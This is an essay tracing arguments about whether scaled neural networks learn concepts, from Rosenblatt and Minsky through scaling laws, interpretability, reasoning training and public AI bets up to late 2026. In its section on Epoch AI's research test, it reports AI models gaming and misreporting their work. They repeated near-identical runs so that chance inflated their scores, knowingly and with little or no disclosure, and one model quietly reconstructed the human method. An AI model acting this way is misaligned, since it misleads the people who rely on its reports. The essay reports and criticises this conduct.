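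Frank Rosenblatt demonstrated the Mark I perceptron in 1960. It learned letters and simple shapes from examples labelled with the right answers. The forecast that this design would soon form its own concepts was wrong. Networks with many trained layers did later form categories that nobody had given them, and they now translate speech and summarise papers. The broader hopes for the perceptron were therefore met, but by a different design.

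### What Minsky and Papert proved

Marvin Minsky and the mathematician Seymour Papert analysed such machines in *Perceptrons* (1969). In their version, each of many small detectors takes input from some of the points in a picture. A single output unit multiplies each detector's signal by a weight, adds up the results and outputs yes if the total exceeds a threshold. Training can change the weights but not the detectors.

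One of their examples was parity, the question of whether the number of black points is odd. Take a picture with only two points, and a detector for each. If the weights are w₁ and w₂ and the threshold is θ, the machine has to meet four conditions:

1. With no black points the answer is no, so 0 ≤ θ.
2. With only the first point black the answer is yes, so w₁ > θ.
3. With only the second point black the answer is yes, so w₂ > θ.
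4. With both points black the answer is no, so w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ.

Conditions 2 and 3 together give w₁ + w₂ > 2θ. Since θ is not negative, 2θ is at least θ, so w₁ + w₂ > θ, which contradicts condition 4. No weights can satisfy all the conditions, however long the training lasts.

Their general result is that computing parity for a picture of n points requires at least one detector that sees all n. Suppose each detector sees at most k points, and some set of weights computes parity. Parity depends only on how many points are black, so averaging the weights over every rearrangement of the points gives weights that also work. The total then depends only on the number of black points, m, and is a polynomial in m of degree at most k. As m goes from 0 to n, the right answer changes n times, so the polynomial has to cross the threshold n times. A polynomial of degree k can cross it at most k times, so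 k must be at least n. For the perceptron's 400 light sensors, at least one detector would have to look at all 400.

An extra layer removes the difficulty in the two-point case. One unit in the middle detects that at least one point is black, another detects that both are, and the output unit turns on if only the first is active. Minsky and Papert knew that layered machines could compute such things, but nobody had a good method for training them. Without proving that no such method existed, they offered their "intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile", and called confirming or rejecting it an important research problem.

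In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams used backpropagation to train networks with middle layers, including on small parity problems. Minsky and Papert's theorem is still correct, but their judgement about deeper networks was wrong, though it took decades to become clear how wrong. In the 1988 edition of *Perceptrons* they still doubted, with good reason at the time, that successes on small problems would carry over to large ones.

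### Sutton, Kaplan and Gwern

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, based *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) on the history of chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He argued that researchers in each field first built their knowledge of the subject into their programs, which helped for a while, but that general methods that could use more computing power later outperformed those programs. He recommended building in only the methods by which a machine can discover things, not what people have already discovered.

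Sutton based his forecast on a trend, which is a weaker basis than an explanation of the trend. Rodney Brooks replied within days that the winning systems contained plenty of human ingenuity. Convolutional networks, for instance, work well on pictures partly because of an assumption people built into them. Brooks thought researchers had moved their knowledge from the program into the design of the network and the choice of training data.

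A year later Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI put numbers to the trend for language models. They measured loss, the quantity that training reduces. For each token of text, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and the total is averaged over many tokens. When data and training time were plentiful, the loss L depended on the number of parameters N (the adjustable connection strengths, leaving out those that encode the vocabulary) as follows:

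L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

For a model with a billion parameters, the fraction in brackets is 88,000, and L is about 2.38. For ten billion, the fraction is 8,800, and L is about 1.99. This tenfold increase cuts the loss by 16% and raises the typical probability that the model gives the right token from about 9% to about 14%. Each further tenfold increase cuts the loss by another 16%, so halving the loss takes a model about 9,000 times larger. Kaplan's group found similar formulas for data and computing power. The exact shape of a transformer made little difference, but transformers used long passages of text much better than an older type of recurrent network did.

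The trend held for models much larger than those used to derive the formula. Kaplan's group had also recommended spending most of any extra computing power on a larger model, but in 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind showed that model size and the amount of training data should grow at about the same rate. Their 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, beat a model four times its size that had trained on much less text.

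The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen turned such results into a claim about intelligence in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), an essay prompted by GPT-3. The strong version of the hypothesis is that once researchers have an architecture that works at any size, they can simply train ever larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will appear because it is the easiest way to do well on all the tasks and data. A model that predicts text first learns which letters and words are common, then grammar. Its remaining errors come from passages where prediction requires knowing who is in the room or which conclusions follow from earlier statements. To remove them, it has to learn something about people, objects and logic.

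Unlike Kaplan's formula, the strong hypothesis claims that scale is enough for a network to acquire concepts, and it proposes a cause. But it is vague about how much scale is needed, so a believer can always respond to a failure by asking for a larger network. Lenat's prediction could be shown to be wrong because he specified how many frames and years Cyc would need.

### Why the loss doesn't tell you which concepts will appear

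The loss is an average over all kinds of text, so learning a single concept hardly changes it. Suppose understanding "twice" matters for one token in 10,000, and learning it raises the probability a model gives the right token in those places from 10% to 90%. The model's loss on those tokens falls by 2.2, but its average loss falls by only 0.00022. In Kaplan's formula, growing from one billion to ten billion parameters reduces the average loss about 1,700 times as much. Two models could therefore have the same loss even if only one had learned "twice".

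Eric Michaud and colleagues suggested in 2023 how a network's loss can fall smoothly even when it learns in sudden steps. They trained small networks on many parity problems, each about a different small set of digits, and made some problems much more common than others. The networks learned each problem fairly abruptly, the common ones first, but the average loss fell smoothly because it combined many small steps. If language works in a similar way, predicting when a concept will appear requires knowing how often it helps with prediction and how hard it is to learn, neither of which is in the formula.

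The way researchers score a task can also produce an apparent jump. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in 2023 that many abilities that seemed to emerge suddenly in large models had been improving steadily. A model that gets each digit of a sum right half the time will get a whole five-digit answer right 3% of the time. If its accuracy per digit rises to 90%, it will get the whole answer right 59% of the time. This explains some of the surprises, but someone who needs the whole answer still could not have predicted that 59% from the loss curve.

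OpenAI used such curves to predict GPT-4's final loss accurately from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth as much computing power. It also predicted the model's success rate on a set of programming problems, but said that some abilities remained hard to predict. One test required the model to judge whether a bet had been wise regardless of how it turned out. Among earlier models, larger ones had done worse on this test, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

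### Cats, spiders and opposites

Finding out which concepts a network has learned therefore means looking inside it. In 2012 Quoc Le, Andrew Ng and colleagues at Google and Stanford trained a network with a billion connections on ten million unlabeled still images from YouTube videos, using 1,000 machines for three days. They then searched for single units that responded to particular things. The best unit for cats distinguished them from other pictures with 74.8% accuracy, and the best unit for faces was 81.7% accurate. Answering "no" every time would have been 64.8% accurate.

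This came closer to Rosenblatt's promise than anything he built, but the cat unit detected cats rather poorly. The researchers also needed labels to find it, and they had designed the network for vision, with each unit taking input from only a small patch of the layer below.

In 2021, Gabriel Goh and colleagues at OpenAI found more abstract units in CLIP, a network trained to match 400 million pictures with their captions. One unit responded to photographs of spiders, the written word "spider" and drawings of Spider-Man. Covering cases that don't look alike is part of what makes a concept abstract. Such units also led CLIP to make an error that people seldom make, treating a thing and its written name as interchangeable. When the researchers stuck a paper label reading "iPod" on an apple, the model was 99.7% confident that it was looking at an iPod.

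Most units in a language model respond to a jumble of unrelated things, because the network stores more features than it has units, by giving them overlapping patterns. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to separate them. It works roughly like this:

1. It reads the model's internal state x, a list of several thousand numbers.
2. It calculates a strength fᵢ for each of perhaps millions of possible features, and sets negative strengths to zero.
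3. It tries to rebuild x by adding up one fixed vector dᵢ per feature, each multiplied by its strength.
4. Training minimises |x − Σ fᵢdᵢ|² + λ Σ fᵢ. The second term penalises active features, so that only a few remain active at once.
5. Researchers, or another model, look at the texts that activate a feature and give it a name.

In 2024 Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic used sparse autoencoders to extract up to 34 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet. One feature became active for mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and for pictures of it, although the autoencoder had been trained only on text. When the researchers held this feature at ten times its normal maximum activation, the model described itself as the bridge. The set of features was far from complete. The model could list all the boroughs of London, but the researchers found features for only about 60%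 of them.

A relation such as "opposite" is a better test of abstraction than a particular thing such as a bridge. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completed "the opposite of small is" in English, French and Chinese. Largely the same features for "small" and "opposite" were active in all three languages, and other features then supplied the answer in the right language. When the researchers replaced the features for "opposite" with those for "synonym", the model gave a synonym. When they replaced the features for "small" with those for "hot", it answered "cold". The relation and the thing it applied to could therefore be changed separately, much as Fodor and Pylyshyn would have required. The proportion of features shared between languages was also more than twice as high in Haiku as in a smaller model, which is some evidence that increasing a model's size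 makes its features more abstract.

In the same work, published in 2025, the tracing method gave a satisfying picture for only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried. Haiku also misdescribed how it added 36 and 59. One path estimated the size of the answer while another worked out the last digit, but when asked how it had done the sum, the model described carrying the one.

Other researchers have questioned the features themselves. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders twice on the same data from a Llama 3 model, changing only the random starting values, and found that only about 30% of the features matched. Thomas Heap and colleagues applied autoencoders to language models with random connection strengths and got features that an automatic test rated about as interpretable as those from trained models, so a good score on that test is little evidence that a model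 has learned anything. In March 2025 a team at Google DeepMind reported that a simple linear probe, trained directly on examples, recognised harmful requests better than the autoencoder features, especially in unfamiliar conditions.

These results count more against autoencoders than against the networks. A linear probe can detect harmful requests from the model's internal state, so the information is there. The autoencoder's features fail to capture it, which shows that the tool is unreliable, but the network may still have the concept. The experiments in which researchers altered a feature and the answer changed as expected are also better evidence than any label, and random networks cannot reproduce them.

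In 2025, Akarsh Kumar, Kenneth Stanley and colleagues raised a more awkward criticism for supporters of scaling. They compared two tiny networks that drew the same picture of a skull. One had evolved step by step as people chose pictures they liked, and changing a single connection in it opened and closed the mouth. The other had learned the picture by standard training. It reproduced the picture perfectly but had no separate part for the mouth, and changes to its connections mostly distorted the whole image. Nobody knows how far this applies to large models. Work on ConceptARC puzzles by Mondorf and colleagues in 2026 suggests something in between, since the model had formed general groupings, but not quite the ones people use.

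### "Hitting a wall"

In *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (March 2022), Gary Marcus argued that the scaling laws were observations that, like Moore's law, might stop holding, and that they measured how well systems predicted words rather than comprehension, which was what mattered. He thought that systems that only recognised patterns would stay unreliable, and that the way forward was to combine them with symbols.

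The point about measurement was right, as the example of "twice" shows, but the title's claim that deep learning was hitting a wall was wrong. Within thirteen months Google had released PaLM and OpenAI had released GPT-4, both much better at reasoning than the models Marcus had criticised, and neither had symbols built in. Reading the title as a prediction of some more distant limit would make it impossible to disprove, and the article was plainly about the systems of its day.

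Better evidence of a slowdown came three years later. In February 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.5 as its largest model so far. Andrej Karpathy, who had worked at OpenAI, estimated that its pretraining used about ten times as much computing power as GPT-4's. GPT-4.5 had the usual fine-tuning for conversation, but not the reinforcement learning that OpenAI was already using to train models to reason. The table gives OpenAI's own results and includes o3-mini, a much cheaper model that had that training.

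| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 38.2% | 62.5% | 15.0% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA) | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% |
| A school mathematics contest (AIME 2024) | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% |

GPT-4.5 improved on GPT-4o in every area, most clearly in factual knowledge, so pretraining still worked. In mathematics, however, training a cheaper model to reason improved results far more than using a larger model did. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 from its API within months.

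### Practice, and time to think

Reinforcement learning for reasoning starts from a pretrained model and problems whose answers a program can check. In the method that DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, the model writes a group of attempts at the same problem, and each attempt gets a reward r of 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Each attempt then receives a score:

A = (r − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

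If 4 of 16 attempts succeed, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success scores about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. Training makes the tokens in successful attempts more probable and those in failed attempts less probable. During training, DeepSeek's model improved from 15.6% to 71.0% on the same mathematics contest, and its chains of reasoning grew longer.

Longer reasoning gives a network more test-time compute, which can help with problems such as parity, the question of whether a row of digits contains an odd number of 1s. The answer is hard to see at a glance when the row is long, but easy to find by going through the digits one at a time and noting after each whether the count so far is odd or even. In 2024 Juno Kim and Taiji Suzuki proved that a simplified transformer learns parity quickly when trained with such intermediate results, but needs impractically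 many training steps without them.

The scaling hypothesis's original prediction about pretraining deserves more credit if reinforcement learning brings out abilities a model already has than if it creates new ones. Yang Yue and colleagues reported in April 2025 that models trained this way did better than their pretrained originals on a single attempt, but that the originals caught up and often overtook them when both had hundreds of attempts. On that evidence, pretraining had already supplied the ideas, and reinforcement learning only made the model use them more reliably. A month later, a team at NVIDIA found that with much longer training a model could solve some kinds of puzzle that its original never solved in any number of attempts. Both results come from small models.

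### What "scale" has come to mean

In 2025, two people whom advocates of scaling had often quoted distanced themselves from language models. In September, Sutton told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that such models were a dead end. He said they learn to imitate what people write, but have no goals of their own and don't find out what happens when they act. He granted that they use enormous computing power, but they also absorb a great deal of human knowledge. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would be another instance of his "bitter lesson".

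Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and a leader in scaling, said in December 2024 that pretraining as people knew it would end, because there is only one internet to train on. In November 2025 he told Patel that 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling and that the field was returning to an age of research, now with bigger computers. He doubted that a hundred times more scale would transform everything. He was most troubled that the models generalised much worse than people.

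Sutton can fairly say that his view had not changed, since his essay never mentioned language models and he had spent his career on learning from experience. Sutskever did revise his view, even though he had strong reasons to want the older one to be true. Gwern's essay is harder to classify. Gwern wrote of all the tasks and data, which leaves room for reinforcement learning, but the essay's central argument was about what a network must learn to predict text.

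"Scale" now refers to larger models, more text, more training on problems with checkable answers, longer reasoning, and many attempts at once, so the claim about scale needs to be judged separately for each meaning.

| Claim | Verdict in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| The loss will keep falling predictably as language models grow | Right over the range that companies have tried, with corrected formulas |
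| A large general-purpose network will learn abstract concepts that nobody built in | Right |
| Larger pretraining runs will by themselves bring reliable reasoning | Right outcome by another route |
| Pretraining on text alone is enough for general intelligence | Not yet decided |
| General methods that use more computing power will overtake built-in human knowledge | Right so far |
| Scale is all that is needed, where "scale" means any use of computing power | Too vague to score |

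The scaling camp would most like a better mark on its claim about reliable reasoning. Its members could argue that reinforcement learning is also general and also improves with computing power. That is true, and it is why Sutton's broader claim fares well. But researchers had to notice that larger pretraining runs were bringing too little improvement, and find a different kind of training. That new method shouldn't count as more of the old one if a network's own notes don't count as the symbols Marcus wanted engineers to build in.

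The verdict "not yet decided" is generous in one respect, because few supporters of scaling said how much pretraining would be enough, and the leading companies changed their methods before anyone found out. The companies are unlikely to return to their earlier methods.

### Research, where the answers are not known in advance

Reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the answer, which isn't possible in much of research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training technique, then compared the results with a method from a recent paper that neither model had seen. In that method, called self-distillation policy optimization, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Each model had 3,000 hours of processor time for experiments and no internet access.

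GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's improvement on a generous reading, and 15% after the researchers accounted for how much its technique slowed training. Even that smaller gain seems to have come from methods it already knew. Claude Fable 5 achieved no improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical runs so that chance would make a useless method look better, and their reasoning shows they knew it would have this effect. Fable 5 mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol did not mention them.

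Newer models did better but still fell short, even though the paper was apparently in their training data. GPT-6 Astra built its entry on a partial reconstruction of the human method without disclosing it. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method but gave up after several experiments went badly. Owen and Bye take this as a sign that carrying out ideas is a bottleneck, as well as having them. Their comparison covers only one problem and sets a high bar. The paper was a success chosen from many human attempts, and most researchers with the same budget would not have found the method either.

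Epoch AI's other test gave six models 11 of its own everyday tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements that a human employee would have to meet. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that required judgement or picking up a style from examples. They could suggest promising research directions but had difficulty turning them into experiments that someone could carry out.

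One of Astra's mistakes came in a pilot experiment, where it set the limit on answer length too low, so that 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as a main finding about the abilities of the models it was studying. Astra could surely explain the difference between a result and an equipment fault if asked, but it did not apply that concept to its own experiment, where nobody had pointed out that it mattered.

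In November Epoch AI repeated the exercise with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of the six models met the standard for employees, not even the two that ranked highest on Epoch AI's benchmark index.

These are capability tests, so they can't show whether the models lack a concept or have it and fail to use it. The results fit Sutskever's complaint about generalisation but don't establish a limit. Hong and colleagues had to drop one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try. Epoch AI now automates part of that job.

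## Public bets with dates and terms

Most people who argue about what machines can learn do so in essays, where they can reinterpret their claims later. A few have made wagers instead. A good wager fixes the task, deadline and judge in advance, and the opponent has a reason to object to loose wording. People still have to decide whether a result meets the terms and whether the task fairly tested the ability in dispute.

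### A fox wearing lipstick

In June 2022 Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, tried to design stained-glass windows with OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2. It drew the right things but combined them wrongly. When he asked for a woman with a raven on her shoulder, one result was half human and half raven. Alexander guessed that a slightly better language model would fix most such errors. A reader called Vitor replied that the program lacked an internal model of the world, and that truly solving the problem might be as hard as building human-level AI.

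They agreed to give five prompts to the best image model available on June 1, 2025. Alexander, in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, gives the full wording. In short, the scenes were:

- in stained glass, a woman in a library, and on her shoulder a raven with a key in its mouth
- in oils, a man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat
- as digital art, a child crossing a desert on a llama that has a bell on its tail
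- as a 3D render, an astronaut in space holding a fox wearing lipstick
- in pixel art, a farmer inside a cathedral with a red basketball

The model would draw ten pictures for each of five prompts. Alexander would win $100 if at least three of the prompts had at least one picture that was right in every detail. Gwern Branwen, who wrote *The Scaling Hypothesis*, would settle any dispute.

Allowing ten attempts per prompt made this easier than it sounds. A model that got each scene right only one time in ten would have a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of producing at least one correct picture for a given prompt, and about a 77% chance of passing three or more prompts.

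Three months later, Alexander claimed victory in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, using pictures from Google's Imagen. Imagen refused to draw people, so he had replaced them with robots. He thought the pictures of the cat, the llama and the basketball met the terms. Readers protested, and Surge AI, a company that pays people to evaluate AI output, showed the pictures to ten of its workers. Nine accepted the best cat picture. They split evenly over the llama, because the object near its tail looked more like a globe than a bell, and none thought the robot with the basketball looked like a farmer. Alexander withdrew his claim.

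Other people also expected a win too soon. The community on the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of a win during 2023 at 90% (*In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality*, 2022). In January 2024, Chen's *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet* reported that Surge AI's workers still did not pass either model. In late 2024, *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3* gave Google's next model four out of five. Alexander counted three in Imagen 3 pictures from the same period.

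On the final day GPT-4o passed all five, each on the first try. Gwern agreed that Alexander had won, and accepted the ball as red because the whole picture had a yellow tint.

Vitor's forecast was therefore wrong, but it is less clear why the models improved. Alexander took the result as a sign that better pattern-matching eventually becomes what people call understanding. But OpenAI had changed the design as well as the scale. DALL-E 2 gradually turned random noise into a picture, while GPT-4o's image generator built the picture piece by piece, much as a language model writes text.

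Marcus, in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, accepted that Alexander had won but not that the models had mastered combining concepts. He argued that the prompts had been public for three years, so a company could have trained on pictures like them. He soon found new scenes that GPT-4o got wrong, such as a stage with a one-armed person, a five-legged dog and a three-headed bear. Alexander himself had also found a failure, in a scene where a fox had to hold a basketball and read a newspaper while a raven sat on its shoulder. But memorised prompts cannot be the whole explanation, because Marcus also reported that GPT-4o correctly drew a nightclub scene in which a scientist balanced a red basketball on a blue frisbee.

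Newer models handle more complicated scenes. Willison (2026) shows a picture from ChatGPT Images 2.0 in which a pelican rides a bicycle, an astronaut rides the pelican, and a horse rides the astronaut. Marcus used a horse riding an astronaut as a test in 2022.

### Five tasks for 2029

In May 2022 Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, said he expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI as flexible and resourceful as a person, by 2029. Marcus, in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, offered to bet $100,000 against it. He listed five things that AI would not be able to do in 2029:

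1. Watch a film and say accurately what is going on, including the characters' conflicts and motives.
2. Read a novel and reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text.
3. Work as a competent cook in any kitchen.
4. Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language, or by talking to a user who is not an expert.
5. Turn any proof in the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

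Musk would win if AI managed at least three. Within about a week, others had joined Marcus and raised the stake to $500,000, but Musk did not take the bet.

Marcus reasoned that deep learning handles common situations well but rare ones badly, so the field would need many other techniques, and seven years might be too short to invent them and make them work together. The date is only loosely connected to his long-standing view that a mind needs operations over variables, since somebody might invent the missing techniques sooner.

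In June 2024 he added that a single system would have to do all three tasks. The clarification is reasonable for a bet about general intelligence, and he labelled it as a later addition. But it makes Musk's side harder to win. Since the rule is to judge a prediction by its published words, the 2022 version should be scored without it.

Marcus looks least likely to lose on the cooking task. In September 2026 Rodney Brooks told him that no humanoid robot in use was close to 1% as productive as a person. The other four tasks reappear in a bet that someone did accept.

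### Ten tasks for the end of 2027

Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, made that bet with Marcus on December 30, 2024. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, they list ten tasks, most of them from a list Marcus had drawn up in April 2024 for another offer that Musk ignored. If AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027, Brundage wins and Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses.

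At those odds, an ordinary gambler in Brundage's position would need a 91% chance of winning (20,000 / 22,000) to break even. But both men promised to give away their own stake, win or lose, so the result only decides who picks the charities. They also warned readers that the odds reflected Brundage's confidence and did not imply that Marcus had doubts. In early 2025, forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Brundage a 17% chance.

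A panel of judges acceptable to both sides has wide discretion. The judges decide whether each task is technically feasible at modest cost, such as $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work. They should not fail a task merely because nobody has tried it. The terms allow some tailoring to each task, but not ten entirely separate systems.

| Task | In the 2022 offer | Position in December 2026 |
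|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film and know when to laugh | Yes | Needs a proper trial |
| Answer questions about a new novel | Yes | Probably within reach |
| Write short biographies and obituaries as good as those in the *New York Times* | No | Disputed |
| Learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours | No | Close |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases | No | Probably within reach |
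| Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert | Yes | Undecided |
| Write books that could win a Pulitzer Prize | No | Not met |
| Write screenplays that could win an Oscar | No | Not met |
| Make discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize | No | Disputed |
| Turn proofs into a form a computer can check | Yes | Probably feasible, but needs a trial |

**Films and novels.** A leading model can take in a whole novel at once, and Metaculus forecasters gave a 99% chance that AI would meet the 2022 version of the novel task before 2030. The remaining difficulty is that the bet requires AI to do the task "reliably" but sets no pass mark. The film task needs a film that nobody has reviewed, because a model may have read the plot of anything older. It also needs someone to decide when a viewer should laugh.

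Software can look up every case that a legal brief cites, so a system with access to legal records should be able to avoid inventing any. The judges decide whether the brief is persuasive. Obituaries are harder to check because a detail about someone's childhood may not be recorded in any database. The *New York Times* also has a high standard for obituaries, and Planned Obsolescence (2026), a blog on AI forecasting, still described AI writing as poor in August 2026.

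**Video games.** Claude Opus 4.7 finished *Pokémon Red* in May 2026 after months of play and about 112,000 steps, and a month later Claude Fable 5 finished *Pokémon FireRed* in about 50 hours. Neither game was new, and both have many published guides. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on unpublished ARC-AGI-3 games is stronger evidence, but those are small games on coloured grids, and "almost any new video game" covers much more. Mantell and Stewart also reported in July that models had trouble improving with experience at a complex board game.

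Engineers have used AI to rewrite some very large programs. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Jarred Sumner, July 2026) describes how Claude, supervised by one engineer, translated about 535,000 lines of code into Rust in 11 days. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, November 2026) describes how GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of code in about three and a half months. One engineer did most of this work with a team's support, and the AI cost about $120,000.

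Both projects are far longer than 10,000 lines, but each rewrote an existing program, which is an unusually complete specification. The engineers can run the old and new versions on the same input, and any difference points to a possible mistake. Someone who asks in ordinary language for a booking system for a small hotel has no old version to compare. They may not mention what should happen when two guests book the last room at once, so the AI has to notice the gap and either ask or choose sensibly. The people in charge of the rewrites were also experts. Hardly any human program of that length would count as "bug-free", so the judges will have to decide how many bugs to allow.

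**Books and screenplays.** The book and screenplay tasks, like the one on discoveries, require "little or no human involvement". Brundage loses if AI fails more than two of the ten tasks, so AI has to do at least one of these three even if it does all the others. In August, Planned Obsolescence judged AI's progress on related creative work. It thought AI could probably make a simple story game as good as the worst ones on sale, but clearly not as good as the games its author admires. It had also not found a convincing four-minute film made from a one-paragraph prompt, though it expected one by the end of the year. A screenplay is only text, so even an impressive AI film would not settle the screenplay task.

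**Discoveries.** Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove this 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The proof is 17.4 million lines long and written in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, calls it "truly, genuinely amazing" but says that Alpöge guided the models for months. If so, the proof fails the condition on human involvement.

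De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, go further and argue that a real proof has to give people insight. The bet does not require insight, but it does require a "paradigm-shifting" discovery, which normally means one that changes how other researchers work. De Toffoli and Duede also mention hundreds of other solutions that OpenAI released in October. Brundage may find a better candidate among them if one needed little human help and mathematicians come to build on it.

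Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, from November 2026, describes the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Dozens of AI agents wrote it in 11 days under one researcher. In October, Axiom Math announced in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* that dozens of agents directed by its staff had done the same in 24 days for the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of symmetry. The human proof of the classification takes up about 15,000 pages. Both jobs were much harder than converting a typical paper into computer-checkable form.

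The bet may still be open on this task because its terms require something different. After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about the original wording, he and Ernest Davis, the computer scientist who had framed the task, proposed a trial in which the AI must convert all of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics. The papers may rely only on results in existing formal libraries or on a limited number of extra pages, and the published terms leave that number blank.

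A perfect score is hard to get, since a system that could convert 95% of papers would convert all 20 only 36% of the time. The trial would also sample many areas, whereas Fermat's theorem and the classification were chosen targets. Axiom Math's agents exposed several mistakes in published proofs, most of them minor, and the judges would have to decide whether repairing a proof counts as converting it. They could also decide that the trial is unnecessary, because they are instructed to judge what is feasible.

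Marcus (2026) did not think AI was close to winning. On September 2, he wrote in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* that the number of tasks solved "still looks to be approximately zero". That estimate was defensible if a task counts only after somebody has demonstrated it on the bet's terms, but it seems too low under the bet's actual standard of feasibility, especially since Astra's results and the classification came later. In November, he said that the Riemann proof did not mean AGI had arrived.

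### Which way the forecasters were wrong

Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, scored 18 months of forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, published in October 2026. Superforecasters (people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments) and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also expected too little, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. Todd was more optimistic than most, but he predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of the year, and they reached 94% by September.

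Planned Obsolescence found a smaller error in the same direction. Its author had made ten predictions in January 2026, and by August AI seemed to be reaching the milestones 30–50% faster than expected. Progress in mathematics was far ahead of the predictions, while progress in organising events was roughly on schedule. The author noted that tasks that are easy to specify are easier for AI. This affects every public bet, because people can only bet on what they can specify.

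Some forecasters expected too much. In 2024 Musk claimed that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025, which *2025 in AI predictions* marks as mostly false. It also records that Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that in 2025 one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous problems in mathematics. None of the models did, but OpenAI released a proof for the problem on fluid flow in September 2026. McLau was wrong about the date by less than a year, which is little reason to think he misunderstood what such models could become.

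The more strongly a theory implied a date, the more a wrong date counts against it. Suppose Alexander had a 10% chance of winning by 2025 under Vitor's theory and an 80% chance under his own. His win then favours his theory over Vitor's by 8 to 1. But his chance might also have been 80% under Marcus's explanation, that companies can train on any well-known prompt, in which case the win doesn't favour Alexander's theory over Marcus's explanation.

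The same reasoning applies to Todd's results. Many superforecasters probably had no theory of architecture and expected change to be slower out of habit, so their errors count against that habit. A long run of errors in one direction is more damaging for someone who derived each forecast from a theory. But revenue and test scores tend to rise together, so errors in forecasting them should not count as entirely separate.

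Marcus could win the 2027 bet because no AI has written a prize-winning novel, but that would be almost no evidence about whether networks need built-in variables. He could also lose partly because models learned to use Lean, a symbolic tool of the kind he has long recommended.

He made a more useful prediction in his July 2025 reply to Alexander. He said that people would still easily find failures to combine parts correctly at the end of 2027, because of "limitations inherent in LLMs" (large language models). If such failures have become rare by then in systems without built-in symbols, he will have been wrong about both the date and the reason. If they are still common, he will have been right about the date but not necessarily the reason, because a supporter of scaling who expected slower progress could have made the same prediction.

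## Safety arguments that rest on claims about architecture

Other people have used the same kind of claim that these bets were about to argue that AI is dangerous, or that a particular system is safe. A mistake in one of those arguments could do far more harm than a lost bet.

### Yudkowsky, Hanson and Cyc

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson debated AI risk with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been writing about the dangers of advanced AI for years. Yudkowsky thought a single AI would probably eventually improve so fast, within weeks or even hours, that it became far more capable than everything else. He called this "foom". Hanson mainly disputed that one system could get so far ahead of the others.

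Yudkowsky mocked the way people promoted neural networks as a revolution against logic. He pointed out that networks had also been failing to produce real AI for thirty years, but added that this alone supported no conclusion. His readers still argue about whether he was attacking the networks or only their marketing.

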